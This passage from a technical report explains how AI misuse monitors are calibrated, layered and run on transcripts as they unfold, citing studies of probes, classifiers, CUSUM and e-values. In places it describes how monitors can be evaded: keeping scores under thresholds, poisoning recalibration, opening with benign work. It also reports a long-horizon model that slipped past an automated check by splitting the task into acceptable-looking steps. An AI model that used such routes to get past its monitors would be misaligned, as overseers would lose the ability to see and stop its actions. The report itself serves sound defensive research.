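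Every length band needs its own calibration set. With five bands, 299 transcripts per band give 95% confidence in each threshold separately, but 95% confidence that all five are right takes 459 per band. Long transcripts are usually the scarcest. Only 29 of Alfano and colleagues' synthetic test transcripts reached 128,000 preceding tokens. Even if all 29 had been benign, they could only have supported a guarantee that the false-alarm rate was below about 10%.

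### The Iris Cyber Probe

Alfano and colleagues tested one set of thresholds for their Iris Cyber Probe on several kinds of benign traffic. The probe, published in November 2026, monitors Beam, a language model from Reflection AI.

A language-model judge labelled the segments used to train the probe. It divided each conversation into segments, each with one request, action or explanation. It then worked through a branching list of policy questions about each segment, using only the conversation up to that point. When it was uncertain, it moved to more specific questions or followed both branches, and it assigned a label only if every route led to the same verdict. Fewer than 0.5% of request and assistance segments in each test source stayed unlabelled.

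Benign user requests and benign assistance from the model have different score distributions, so the researchers gave each its own threshold. They calibrated the two together:

1. The suspicion score of a segment is its highest token score.
2. For each of the two roles, find the reference threshold that a chosen share of benign validation segments exceeds, such as 5%.
3. Subtract the reference threshold for its role from each segment's score. The transcript's pooled number is the highest result.
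4. Choose one offset so that at most 5% of benign validation transcripts have a pooled number at or above it, and add the offset to both reference thresholds.

The second step sets the gap between the two thresholds, which a transcript-level target alone cannot determine. The last step applies the direct method to whole transcripts. Alfano and colleagues did not compare this procedure with other ways of calibrating two thresholds together.

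At the 5% setting, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful segments and 94.1% of harmful transcripts. At the stricter 1% target, those figures fell to 65.0% and 80.2%. The transcript rate fell less because the probe has several chances to detect a transcript that contains several harmful segments.

The table shows how much benign traffic the probe flagged with the same thresholds.

| Benign traffic | 1% setting | 5% setting |
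|---|---|---|
| All agent test transcripts | 0.98% | 5.44% |
| – from synthetic attack campaigns | 0.21% | 2.48% |
| – from deployment | 1.32% | 6.93% |
| – from the vendor Handshake | 3.61% | 9.64% |
| – from the vendor Gray Swan | 1.75% | 19.30% |
| Ordinary coding sessions (SWE-chat) | 0.09% | 0.56% |
| Isolated security questions (CyberSecEval) | 2.00% | 5.73% |

The first row shows that the threshold transferred well to new transcripts from the same mix of sources. It flagged 5.44% of them rather than 5%, which is within sampling error. A threshold that flags 5% of 3,846 benign validation transcripts could have a true flag rate of up to about 5.6% at 95% confidence. To guarantee the 1% setting at that confidence, the researchers could have allowed only 28 validation transcripts to exceed the threshold, but they allowed 38. Even the limit of 28 is valid only if the transcripts are independent,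 and theirs included groups of related conversations.

The other rows show how much the rate depends on the traffic. The 5% setting flagged only 18 of 3,217 benign coding sessions, about a tenth of the target rate, but almost a fifth of the benign Gray Swan transcripts. The Gray Swan figure is imprecise (its standard error is 8.6 points), but the difference between coding sessions and real deployment traffic is well established. At this setting, security specialists might see many false alarms even though ordinary programmers would rarely see one.

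Content evidently mattered more than length here, since some of the coding sessions ran to 1.02 million tokens. Beyond 128,000 tokens, the Iris probe flagged fewer sessions than two simpler probes. But 18 false alarms across six length bands are too few to show precisely how the false-alarm rate changes with length.

Detection also varied with the traffic. At the 5% setting, the probe caught 94.7% of harmful requests in the agent transcripts but 78.7% of the isolated ones in CyberSecEval. Calibrating on benign traffic limits false alarms but does not guarantee a detection rate.

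The choice of benign segments for calibration matters. The probe flagged 0.80% of segments in wholly benign transcripts but 21.0% of the benign-labelled segments in harmful ones. When the researchers read some of the latter, many appeared to contain harm that the judge had missed. A segment false-positive rate that mixes the two groups, such as the overall 10.8%, is therefore a poor measure of how often innocent users would trigger an alarm.

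As with requests, the probe trained on segment labels was better at locating harmful assistance, scoring 0.863 against 0.614 for the matched probe trained on transcript labels. Probes trained on segment labels located harm better in all three matched pairs, while those trained on transcript labels were slightly better at ranking whole transcripts. A probe trained on segment labels can still raise its first alarm in the wrong place. Of 2,828 harmful transcripts, the Iris probe first flagged 1,586 within the first harmful segment, 279 before it and 795 after it, and it never flagged 168.

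The researchers tested the probe by replaying the 1,282 attacks that had succeeded out of 15,507 recorded against Beam. The probe flagged all but 87, which reduced the estimated attack success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. The attacker had received no feedback from the probe, so the test does not measure how well the thresholds work against an attacker who tries to keep scores below them.

### When traffic differs from the calibration set

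Suppose that at some threshold 9% of benign security transcripts and 0.1% of other benign transcripts raise an alarm. If a tenth of the calibration set is about security, the overall false-alarm rate measured on it is about 1%. In traffic where only 1% of transcripts are about security, the rate is about 0.2%. If the developer then launches a security product and half the traffic is about security, the rate rises to about 4.6%, although neither the monitor nor any type of transcript has changed.

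A developer who knows the mix of future traffic can weight the calibration transcripts to match it. Otherwise, the developer has to choose between a threshold that suits the average user and one that also limits false alarms for the users whose work looks most suspicious.

Calibration on public data can also set thresholds too high. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of two single-stage systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On real traffic, the systems refused only 0.073% and 0.038%. Lower thresholds would have stopped more attacks while keeping refusals within 0.1%.

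Hard benign examples, which are innocent but resemble harmful ones, help in both calibration and training. The highest-scoring benign transcripts determine the threshold, so a calibration set without hard examples makes it too low. If training teaches the monitor to score these examples lower, developers can lower the threshold without causing more false alarms, and more harmful transcripts will exceed it. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers with and without synthetic conversations based on a written list of harmless topics. Including these conversations improved robustness to attack by over 40%. In preliminary experiments, the researchers also reduced false positives by finding the harmless topics that a classifier refused too often, adding them to the list and retraining.

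Traffic keeps changing after launch, but a developer can watch for this without labels. Because harm is rare, almost all alarms at a 1% false-alarm rate are false, so the total alarm rate is a good estimate of the false-alarm rate. With 100,000 independent transcripts a day, a monitor should raise about 1,000 alarms, with a standard deviation of 31. A day with 1,200 alarms therefore clearly indicates a change, and reviewers can read a sample of the alarms to find out whether the cause is a new kind of benign work or a wave of attacks.

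Resetting the threshold automatically from recent traffic would be risky. An attacker could send thousands of high-scoring messages, which would enter the calibration set as benign and push the threshold up.

### Two-stage review

All these thresholds have to be strict because a false alarm causes a refusal or interrupts a session. In two-stage review, the first alarm only sends the transcript to a stronger classifier that uses more compute, and that classifier makes the decision. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that the first stage can therefore produce many more false positives without frustrating users.

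Let f₁ and d₁ be the false-alarm and detection rates of the first stage. Let f₂ and d₂ be the corresponding rates of the second stage, measured only on transcripts that the first has escalated. Then

overall false-alarm rate = f₁ × f₂

overall detection rate = d₁ × d₂.

Each added stage lowers both the detection rate and the false positive rate. *Optimal Reserve Price for Online Ads Trading Based on Inventory Identification* (2017), which uses the same technique in advertising, gives the example of ten stages that each detect 95% of positives and wrongly pass 52% of negatives. Together they pass 0.14% of negatives but detect only 60% of positives.

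Cunningham and colleagues had already found in 2025 that probes work well as a first stage. The production system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* uses a linear probe to screen all traffic and a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, to examine what the probe escalates. During a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the whole system flagged 0.05%. The second stage cleared all but about one in 110 of the escalated exchanges, so the probe could raise about 110 times as many alarms as the whole system did.

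How much the first stage can escalate then depends mainly on the cost of running the second. In an earlier version, the first stage was a language model that cost a third as much to run as the second, and it escalated about 10% of traffic. In units of one second-stage check, each exchange cost 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. The production system instead uses a probe, which costs almost nothing to run, so each exchange costs about 0.055. This is roughly an eighth as much, which matches the eightfold saving the researchers report.

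The figures below come from the January 2026 preprint. Costs are relative to a previous-generation system of separate input and output classifiers. An "exchange classifier" judges the model's output together with the user's input. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons.

| System | Relative cost | Production traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities found |
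|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two language-model stages | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The version that Cunningham and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026 has the same headline figures, a 0.05% refusal rate and a 40-fold saving in computation relative to the exchange classifier. Anthropic puts the added computation at about 1% of that needed to serve Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for its first system. It also claims an 87% drop in refusals, based on the 0.38% rate that Sharma and colleagues measured for the first system in 2025. The drop is only 32% compared with the last-generation system in the preprint, and the exchange classifier alone refused slightly less than the production system, so the strongest result is the saving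 in computation.

The evidence on robustness is weaker. At the vulnerability rate for the two language-model stages, 198,000 attempts would have produced 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, so finding only one does not establish that the newest system is safer.

The refusal rate is also measured per exchange. If false alarms were independent, a benign session of 100 exchanges would have a 4.9% chance of at least one refusal.

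The second stage can't detect a transcript that the first stage doesn't escalate. The next table applies this to the running example, with an overall false-alarm target of 0.05%. The first two rows are single-stage monitors at that rate. The other rows are first stages that escalate 5.5% of benign transcripts, and their figures are the detection rates they would reach with a perfect second stage.

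| Rule | One strong segment | Twelve moderate segments | 150 faint segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum, single stage | 54% | 20% | 0.4% |
| Mean, single stage | 0.1% | 1% | 69% |
| Maximum as first stage | 88% | 85% | 19% |
| Mean as first stage | 7% | 30% | 99% |
| Maximum and mean, 2.75% each | 84% | about 80% | 97% |

The looser threshold helps every rule, but a first stage that uses only the maximum still fails to escalate 81% of the diluted transcripts to the second stage. Splitting the escalations between the maximum and the mean has little downside and covers all three kinds of harm reasonably well.

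After an exchange is escalated, the production system computes its final score as 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. On attack data, the probe's scores were less correlated with the classifier's than two language-model classifiers' scores were with each other, which helps explain why the combination beat either one alone. Combining the scores improves only the decision made after escalation, so it cannot flag an exchange that the probe scored too low to escalate.

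A first-stage miss is final, so it makes sense to set that threshold on harmful transcripts as well as benign ones. Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold of their earlier two-stage system so that it flagged the vast majority of their recorded attacks. Under the order-statistic rule, a developer who sets the threshold just below the lowest score among 299 independent harmful transcripts can be 95% confident that the first stage misses at most 1% of transcripts like them. But future attacks will probably differ from these transcripts, and the attackers may already know which attacks the monitor catches.

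## Raising alarms while the transcript is still running

To prevent harm, a monitor has to check after every segment whether the evidence so far justifies an alarm, and each check is another chance for a false alarm.

### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

The scaled sum in the running example is the total of the scores so far divided by the square root of their number. After any given segment, a benign transcript's scaled sum has a 1% chance of exceeding 2.33. If the monitor checks for this after each of 1,000 segments, about 14% of benign transcripts raise an alarm at some point. By 100,000 segments, the share is about a quarter. It keeps growing towards 100%, but slowly, because consecutive sums have most of their scores in common.

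Farran (2026) warns in *When Your Model Stops Working* that a team checking a stable model daily at the 5% level will almost certainly see a false alarm within a year. *Who Drifted* (2026) measured this effect for language models that grade other models' answers. A standard test on a rolling window of grades raised false alarms on 75% of the streams without drift in one dataset and 67% in the other.

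Raising the threshold on the scaled sum from 2.33 to about 3.4 solves the problem by holding the false-alarm rate to 1% over all 1,000 checks. The chance of detecting the 150 faint segments, if they are evenly scattered, falls from 93% to about 75%, but many of the alarms come before the transcript ends.

The maximum has the same false-alarm rate whether it is checked throughout the transcript or only at the end, so only rules that accumulate evidence need special treatment. The maximum never falls, so a benign transcript that exceeds the threshold of 4.26 at any point also exceeds it at the end. A strong segment that crosses the threshold raises the alarm immediately.

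### Detection delay

Detection delay is the number of segments between the start of the harm and the alarm. Averaging over detected cases alone can make a monitor look fast when it catches only obvious harm. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, measured delays in tokens on 2,700 generated texts, 943 of which contained a hallucination. The fastest detector raised its alarm an average of 11.5 tokens after the hallucination began, but caught only 24% of cases. When Itkin counted each miss as a delay lasting until the end of the text, the detectors' average delays were between 56 and 66 tokens.

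The false-alarm limit also has to suit the length of the transcripts. Change-detection research usually fixes the average run length, the mean number of benign segments before a false alarm. Itkin's main comparison set it at 100 tokens, although a typical text had about 120. Keeping false alarms to 1% of 1,000-segment transcripts requires an average run length of about 100,000 segments.

When an attack builds up over several turns, a monitor can raise an alarm before any harm is done. *SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures the lead, the number of turns from the alarm to the model's first harmful answer. A negative lead means the alarm came after that answer.

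### Wald's likelihood-ratio test

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald designed a test for data that arrive one item at a time. Applied to a transcript, the test multiplies the segments' likelihood ratios as they come in and stops when the product crosses one of two limits. It classifies the transcript as harmful if the product rises above the upper limit and as benign if it falls below the lower one.

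The upper limit controls false alarms for a simple reason. Every sequence of scores that pushes the product to A or more is at least A times as probable in a harmful transcript as in a benign one. Adding up all such sequences gives

detection rate ≥ A × false-alarm rate.

Since the detection rate cannot exceed 1, the false-alarm rate is at most 1/A. Wald's usual choice is to set A to (1 − miss rate) / false-alarm rate and the lower limit to miss rate / (1 − false-alarm rate). With 1% false alarms and 10% misses, the limits are 90 and about 0.10. If the segments are independent and the two score distributions are known, no other test with the same error rates needs fewer segments on average.

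In the running example, suppose each segment of a harmful transcript has a 15% chance of being faint. A segment with score s then has a likelihood ratio of 0.85 + 0.15 × exp(0.8s − 0.32). In harmful transcripts, the product of these ratios takes about 500 segments, on average, to reach 100. It reaches 100 within 1,000 segments in about 90% of them, while a single check at the end using the same ratio detects 97%.

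The lower limit is a bad idea for safety monitoring because an attacker could evade the test by starting with ordinary work. With this ratio, about 280 benign segments bring the product down to 0.10 on average, and the test then clears the transcript and stops checking it.

### CUSUM for harm that begins partway

Even without the lower limit, a long benign opening can still prevent an alarm. Suppose the 150 faint segments are the last 150 of the 1,000. The log-likelihood ratio for a faint segment is 0.8s − 0.32, which averages −0.32 on benign segments and +0.32 on harmful ones. After 850 benign segments the running total is about −272. The harmful segments add only about 48, so the total stays far below the alarm threshold.

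The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced for factory inspection in 1954, never lets the total fall below zero:

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + log L(sₜ)), starting from C₀ = 0.

C is the strongest evidence in any stretch of segments ending at the current one, so CUSUM works like a window rule whose width adjusts to the scores. Unlike a moving average, which discards old scores at a fixed rate, CUSUM discards them only when later evidence favours a benign transcript.

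For a 1% transcript false-alarm rate at 1,000 segments, C must reach about 9.4. CUSUM then raises the alarm about 30 segments into the harm, on average, leaving time to stop most of it. A useful approximation is

average delay ≈ log(average run length) / D,

where D is the average log-likelihood ratio of a harmful segment. Here it gives 11.5/0.32 = 36 segments.

The same CUSUM would detect the twelve moderate segments at about the fifth if they were adjacent. It would almost always miss the lone strong segment, which adds about 3.7 to the sum. It would detect only about 15% of transcripts in which the 150 faint segments were scattered, because the benign segments between them keep returning the sum to zero.

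Tests on language models suggest that better scores help more than better accumulation. For the hallucination task, Itkin compared a linear classifier of single tokens with the fastest system, a recurrent network whose output fed a CUSUM. The linear classifier took 30.8 tokens to detect a hallucination. Replacing it with a nonlinear one cut the delay by 12.9 tokens, adding CUSUM cut it by another 4.5, and using a recurrent network cut it by 1.9, which is within the margin of error. These delays cover only the hallucinations that each system caught. The nonlinear classifier without CUSUM was slower than the full system, at 17.9 tokens, but it caught 40% of hallucinations, compared with 24% for the full system.

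Yan and colleagues applied CUSUM to risk scores for each turn of a conversation. On their main benchmark, the full system flagged 7.9% of benign conversations, detected 88.7% of attacks and had a lead of 1.11 turns. Without CUSUM, the figures were 13.8%, 93.8% and 1.49 turns. Lowering the alarm threshold would also have raised all three figures, so the comparison does not establish that CUSUM improves detection at a given false-alarm rate.

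Their version also needs a change before anyone uses it on long transcripts. It subtracts the average benign score at each step, so the sum doesn't tend to fall during benign text. If scores are independent with standard deviation 1, the sum reaches 10 after about 100 benign segments, on average. Their conversations averaged about five turns, too few for this to matter. Itkin instead subtracts the midpoint between the benign and harmful averages, which makes the sum drift down on benign text.

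### E-values

An e-value is a nonnegative number that is at most 1 on average when the transcript is benign, so high values are evidence of harm. Constructing one requires only a model of how benign segments score. Likelihood ratios are e-values that also require a model of how harmful segments score, but many simpler quantities are e-values too.

Suppose a monitor flags 10% of benign segments. Let a flagged segment have an e-value of 3 and an unflagged one 7/9. The average over benign segments is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 7/9 = 1, as required. Multiplying the e-values as they arrive gives a running measure of evidence:

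| Segment | Flagged? | E-value | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 2 | Yes | 3 | 2.3 |
| 3 | No | 0.78 | 1.8 |
| 4 | Yes | 3 | 5.4 |
| 5 | Yes | 3 | 16 |
| 6 | No | 0.78 | 13 |
| 7 | Yes | 3 | 38 |
| 8 | Yes | 3 | 114 |

By Ville's inequality (1939), if the monitor raises an alarm when the product reaches 1/a, the chance of a false alarm is at most a, however long the transcript runs. To keep that chance at most 1%, the threshold is 100, so the monitor raises an alarm at the eighth segment of this transcript.

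The proof is easiest to see as a bet. A gambler starts with 1 unit and stakes everything on each segment, and the segment's e-value multiplies the gambler's money. On benign transcripts the bets are fair or worse, so the gambler cannot end with more than 1 unit on average, even by choosing when to stop. Suppose the gambler stops on reaching 1/a, and this happens in a share q of benign transcripts. Those transcripts contribute at least q/a to the average, so q/a is at most 1 and q is at most a.

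The bets are fair only if each e-value averages at most 1 given everything that came before. A topic shared by a transcript's segments breaks this condition. Suppose a tenth of benign transcripts are about computer security, and the monitor flags 30% of their segments, compared with 7.8% elsewhere. The overall flag rate is still 10%, and the e-values average 1 over all benign segments. But within a security transcript they average 1.44, and their product typically reaches 100 after about 30 segments. Nearly every long security transcript would raise a false alarm, so the false alarm rate over all benign transcripts would be at least 10% instead of 1%.

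An average of e-values needs no such condition, because the expected value of a sum does not depend on how its terms are related. *E-values* (Vovk and Wang, 2019) proves that no rule that treats all e-values alike and stays valid under any dependence can give a result that is both above 1 and larger than the plain average. For e-values that are each valid given the past, the product is at least as large as any other valid combination whenever all the e-values are 1 or more.

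That theorem covers a fixed number of e-values. A monitor can still check after each segment by dividing the running total by the planned maximum of 1,000 segments instead of by the number seen so far. The total never falls, so an early alarm means the final average would also have exceeded the threshold.

Averaging loses most of the ability to accumulate evidence. With e-values designed for the strong segment, the average detects it about 58% of the time, compared with 77% for the maximum. With e-values designed for the 150 faint segments, those segments raise the average from 1 to only about 1.13, far below the 100 needed for an alarm.

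### Late harm after a long benign stretch

A running product shrinks during benign text. In the example with flags, 500 benign segments reduce it to about 10^−25. If harm then begins and the monitor flags 30% of segments, the product takes about 400 more segments to reach 100, compared with 30 if the harm had started at the beginning.

One remedy is to start a new product at every segment. In *E-detectors*, Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) combine these products by either adding them or taking the largest. Taking the largest is the CUSUM method when the products are built from likelihood ratios. Raising an alarm when the combined value reaches 1/a guarantees an average run length (the expected number of segments before a false alarm) of at least 1/a. With the sum, a threshold of 100,000 also keeps the chance of a false alarm within 1,000 segments to at most 1%.

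Farran instead gives each starting point a weight w, with all the weights adding up to 1. The monitor needs to store only one number:

Mₜ = eₜ × (Mₜ₋₁ + wₜ).

Each step adds a small new stake and multiplies the whole by the latest e-value. The weighted sum satisfies Ville's inequality, so the threshold can stay at 100 for a 1% false-alarm rate over a transcript of any length. But a product with a small weight has to grow more before it triggers an alarm. With equal weights over 1,000 possible starts, a single product needs 1,000 times as much evidence, or about 22 extra faint segments. Farran's weights, 1/(t(t + 1)), allow for an unlimited number of starts, but for harm that begins at segment 851 they require about 725,000 times as much evidence, or 42 extra segments. Shin and colleagues point out that limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm makes the detection delay grow with the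 logarithm of the time of the change.

Restarts work best for harm that continues once it has begun. If only one segment is strong, smaller bets work better. An e-value designed for a transcript in which every segment has a shift of 5 typically falls to about 1/270,000 on a single benign segment. An e-value designed for a transcript in which only one segment in 1,000 is harmful cannot fall below 0.999, so a thousand benign segments reduce the product only to about 0.37. With an alarm threshold of 100, this product detects the strong segment about 58% of the time if it comes at the start of the transcript and 50% if it comes at the end.

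### E-valuator: learning the ratio from a verifier's scores

Real monitors do not come with known likelihood ratios. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, which first appeared in December 2025, learn them from examples. Their aim is to stop agents whose final answer will be wrong. A verifier, which is a model that judges an agent's progress, gives a score after each step, and their method turns these scores into alarms:

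1. Collect runs with known outcomes, and divide them into two parts.
2. On the first part, train a separate classifier for each step t to predict from the first t scores the probability g that the run will succeed.
3. Convert the prediction into a likelihood ratio, (1 − g)/g × r/(1 − r), where r is the share of runs that succeed.
4. On the second part, record the highest ratio that each successful run reaches, and set the alarm threshold with the order-statistic rule described earlier.

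The fourth step is needed because the learned ratios are estimates, and Ville's inequality does not apply to estimates. A version that relied on a variant of the inequality exceeded its false-alarm limit on two of the three datasets in the main comparison. The calibrated version stayed within its limit on all six datasets, which covered mathematics and question answering with three agents.

| HotpotQA, false-alarm limit 40% | False alarms | Failing runs detected |
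|---|---|---|
| Raw verifier score as a probability | 60% | 84% |
| Learned ratio, variant of Ville's threshold | 41% | 84% |
| Learned ratio, calibrated threshold | 31% | 78% |
| Raw score, calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |

The learned ratio's large lead in the last two rows is not conclusive, because the raw score used less than a third of its false-alarm allowance. A fair comparison would give both methods the same actual false-alarm rate. A 40% limit is also far too loose for a safety monitor, though it may be reasonable for deciding when to abandon a calculation.

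Stopping early saved computation. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, the agent answered 57% correctly when it always ran to the end. With early stopping based on the learned ratio, it answered 49% correctly and used 84% of the tokens of full runs. Methods based on the verifier's score alone needed more than 98% of the tokens for similar accuracy.

Splitting the labelled runs between learning an agent monitor and calibrating it leaves less data for each. *Learn then Bet* (2026) instead uses the same runs for both, and proves bounds on the monitor's false alarms and misses.

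### A single threshold can do as well

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, from July 2026, tested whether the learned ratios are necessary. Its monitor raises an alarm as soon as one score crosses a fixed threshold. In one version, conformal risk control sets the threshold. Given n benign calibration transcripts and a limit ε on the false-alarm rate, the rule chooses the most sensitive threshold for which

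(number of calibration transcripts that raise an alarm + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε.

With 1,000 benign transcripts and a 1% limit on the false-alarm rate, conformal risk control allows nine transcripts to raise an alarm, while the order-statistic rule with 95% confidence allows only four. Conformal risk control is less strict because it limits the false-alarm rate only on average over possible calibration sets. The researchers also tested a stricter threshold that keeps the rate within the limit with high probability.

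They compared both thresholds with two versions of E-valuator, one using Ville's threshold and one using a calibrated threshold. They ran all four monitors on the same scores.

| Data and source of scores | Detected the most | Earliest alarms |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, a model that checks each step | E-valuator with Ville's threshold at strict limits; calibrated E-valuator level with the stricter single threshold | Single thresholds |
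| FineHarm, a classifier trained on this dataset | Single thresholds, close to 100% | Single thresholds |
| Anthropic's red-teaming conversations, Llama Guard | Calibrated E-valuator, below 80% | Single thresholds |

E-valuator led on MATH, but with answers from Mistral-7B, the version with Ville's threshold exceeded its false-alarm limit at both 5% and 10%. Sadhuka and colleagues found the same failure. Strict limits like these matter most to a safety monitor.

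On MATH, the single thresholds flagged wrong answers about halfway through, and the E-valuator monitors flagged them much later. The delay is a fraction of the whole output, so it does not show how soon after the first mistake the alarm came. It also covers only the unsafe outputs each monitor caught, so a monitor that eventually catches some difficult cases will have a longer average delay than one that misses them.

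The quality of the scores again mattered more than the rule. When the researchers replaced the step-checking model with the language model's own confidence in its tokens, detection at a false-alarm limit of about 30% fell from over 90% to about 50%.

These results do not show how to pool scores from isolated segments. In both papers, the verifier reads everything up to the current step, so each score reflects the earlier evidence. If an agent makes five small mistakes, the score after the fifth can reflect all of them, and a threshold on that score may be enough. When a monitor sees each segment alone, no score reflects the other segments, and applying a single threshold is the same as using the maximum rule, which detects the 150 faint segments 5% of the time. Multiplying the correct likelihood ratios detects them about 90% of the time.

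E-valuator is also hard to extend to such long transcripts. With 1,000 segments it would need 1,000 classifiers, the last taking 1,000 scores as input, and Sadhuka and colleagues trained theirs on a few hundred runs. It is more practical to learn one likelihood ratio for a single segment, accumulate it across segments with CUSUM or a weighted mixture of starting points, and calibrate the threshold on the highest value each benign transcript reaches.

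## What pooling cannot recover: harm visible only in combination

Suppose a user asks an agent to review an invoice, and the agent pays it. The request and the payment are each routine on their own, and the payment is harmful only because the user never authorised it. *Agent Safety From Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) uses a similar case to explain why guard models, language models trained to label text safe or unsafe, do poorly on agent transcripts in which no single message reads as harmful.

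A monitor that scores segments separately has no basis for scoring "review this invoice" as more suspicious than "pay this invoice", and it scores the payment without using either request. A transcript in which the agent pays an invoice it was only asked to review then gets the same scores as a benign one in which the user asked for the payment. No pooling rule can distinguish the two, because its input is identical.

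### The exact limit

Any pooling rule with a threshold raises an alarm on some set of possible score sequences. The false-alarm rate is the probability that a benign transcript's scores fall in that set, and the detection rate is the probability that a harmful transcript's scores do. If the scores have the same joint distribution in harmful and benign transcripts, the two rates are equal for any set. A rule with a 1% false-alarm rate then detects 1% of harmful transcripts, no better than raising alarms at random. This applies even to a neural network trained on the scores, and to the likelihood ratio, which is always 1 in this case.

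When the distributions differ slightly, a little detection is possible:

detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ D,

where D, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of score sequences. If D is 0.05, no rule with a 1% false-alarm rate can detect more than 6% of harmful transcripts.

Harmful and benign transcripts can differ in how their scores occur together, even if each score looks benign by itself. Suppose every transcript has exactly two high scores, which are adjacent in harmful transcripts and far apart in benign ones. The mean, the maximum and every other rule that ignores order do no better than chance, but a rule that looks at two adjacent segments at a time separates the transcripts perfectly.

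Unlike harm visible only in combination, diluted harm is easier to detect in longer transcripts, because each faint segment adds a little information. If 15% of segments have the running example's shift of 0.8, the mean score detects 33% of transcripts with 250 segments, 93% of those with 1,000 and practically all of those with 4,000. If harmful and benign transcripts have the same joint distribution of scores, the detection rate is 1% at every length.

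Jiao and Anderson tested a case close to the limit, using pairs of agent transcripts that differed only in the description of the tool the agent called. That difference made the call unsafe in one transcript of each pair. A monitor that scored only the messages would have to give both transcripts the same scores. Three guard models also received the tool descriptions, but their scores ranked the unsafe transcript higher no more often than chance. The information was present in the guards' internal states, because a simple linear readout of those states ranked up to 94% of the pairs correctly. Adding context to a monitor's input therefore helps only if the monitor's score reflects that context.

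### Judging a response within its exchange

The smallest extension of context is to judge the response together with the prompt, as the exchange classifier of Cunningham and colleagues does. It first checks the user's prompt, then checks the response in batches of tokens as the model produces them. Each check of the response includes the prompt as context, and the classifier reuses stored computations to avoid processing the prompt again.

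Attackers found high-risk vulnerabilities in the exchange classifier about half as often as in the older system of separate input and output classifiers, but the difference could easily be luck. At the older system's rate, the 226,000 attempts on the exchange classifier would have produced about four vulnerabilities, and two or fewer would turn up about one time in five. The only attack on the exchange classifier that worked on all eight test questions took 100 hours to find, while the four on the older system took an average of 27 hours. The exchange classifier required 50% more computation, but the two-stage design described earlier saved more than that.

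### Reviewing the whole trajectory

For an agent, the equivalent is to judge each action in light of everything before it. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, measured the benefit on simulated agent runs in which a user pursued a harmful goal through requests that each seemed innocent. They prompted the language model Gemma 4 26B-A4B to rate suspicion from 1 to 10 and pooled the ratings by taking the maximum.

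The last column of the table gives the share of harmful runs in which the first alarm came at a useful time, between the agent's first harmful commitment and the step that achieved the goal. Each figure in the last two columns is the best achievable with a false-alarm rate of at most 10%.

| What the monitor rated | AUROC | Harmful runs detected | First alarm at a useful time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's latest message, no context | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% |
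| Agent's latest action, all earlier messages as context | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Intent of all the tasks together | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% |

Context raised detection by about 16 percentage points. But the monitor without context still detected most of the harmful runs, so many of the agent's actions must have looked suspicious on their own, and these runs were far from the extreme case where harm is visible only in combination. Most of the badly timed alarms came too early, often during preparatory steps that did no harm.

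The monitor that rated overall intent failed on a second test, with an AUROC of 0.521. In every run of that test, a tool's output contained a malicious instruction. The agent followed it in the harmful runs and refused it in the benign ones, so a monitor that reacted to the instruction itself could not separate them. The monitor that rated the agent's actions scored 0.985.

The main drawback is that the monitor must reread the history at every step. Waiting until the end requires only one reading, but GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* points out that the agent has already acted by then. *PASTABench* (2026) makes the same objection to guards that judge only completed trajectories.

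OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes trajectory monitoring in use. During internal tests, a model built for very long tasks got past an automated check through a series of steps that could each look acceptable. The company paused access and added a monitor that reviews the trajectory as it develops and can pause the session until the user has looked at it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions and missed only low-severity ones. The company gave no detection or false-alarm rates, but it said that the first version was deliberately conservative and that it was still reducing unnecessary interruptions.

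### Carrying memory forward

A monitor can avoid rereading by keeping a memory of fixed size and updating it after each segment. Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *DeepContext*, do this with a recurrent neural network. A small language model turns each user message into a list of numbers, and the network combines these with its memory h:

hₜ = (1 − zₜ)·hₜ₋₁ + zₜ·cₜ,

where c is the proposed new content, computed from the current message and the old memory. The formula resembles the exponential moving average, but h is a list of 2,048 numbers instead of one score, and the network computes a separate weight z for each of them at every turn. It can therefore learn to store a fact, such as that the user asked only for a review, and keep it until a payment makes it relevant. The final classifier receives both the memory and the current message, so that the memory does not smooth away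 one blatant request.

On 210 harmful and 800 benign conversations, DeepContext reached an F1 score of 0.84, compared with 0.67 for two open guard models. F1 is an average of precision and detection rate that is high only when both are high. Its network took less than 20 milliseconds per turn on an inexpensive graphics processor, but training it required 437,058 conversations, about a fifth of them malicious. The comparison, which comes from the company Highflame, is weakened by a difference in conversation length. The harmful conversations had a median of seven turns and the benign ones four, so a network that simply became more likely to raise an alarm with every turn would have beaten chance.

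Memory can also extend across transcripts, to catch harm that someone has spread over several accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an ordinary monitor scores each request before the system groups it with similar requests from other users. The system then uses top-K pooling to decide what to read more closely. If the sum of the highest few scores in a group exceeds a threshold, a language model reads those requests together and decides whether they belong to one harmful project.

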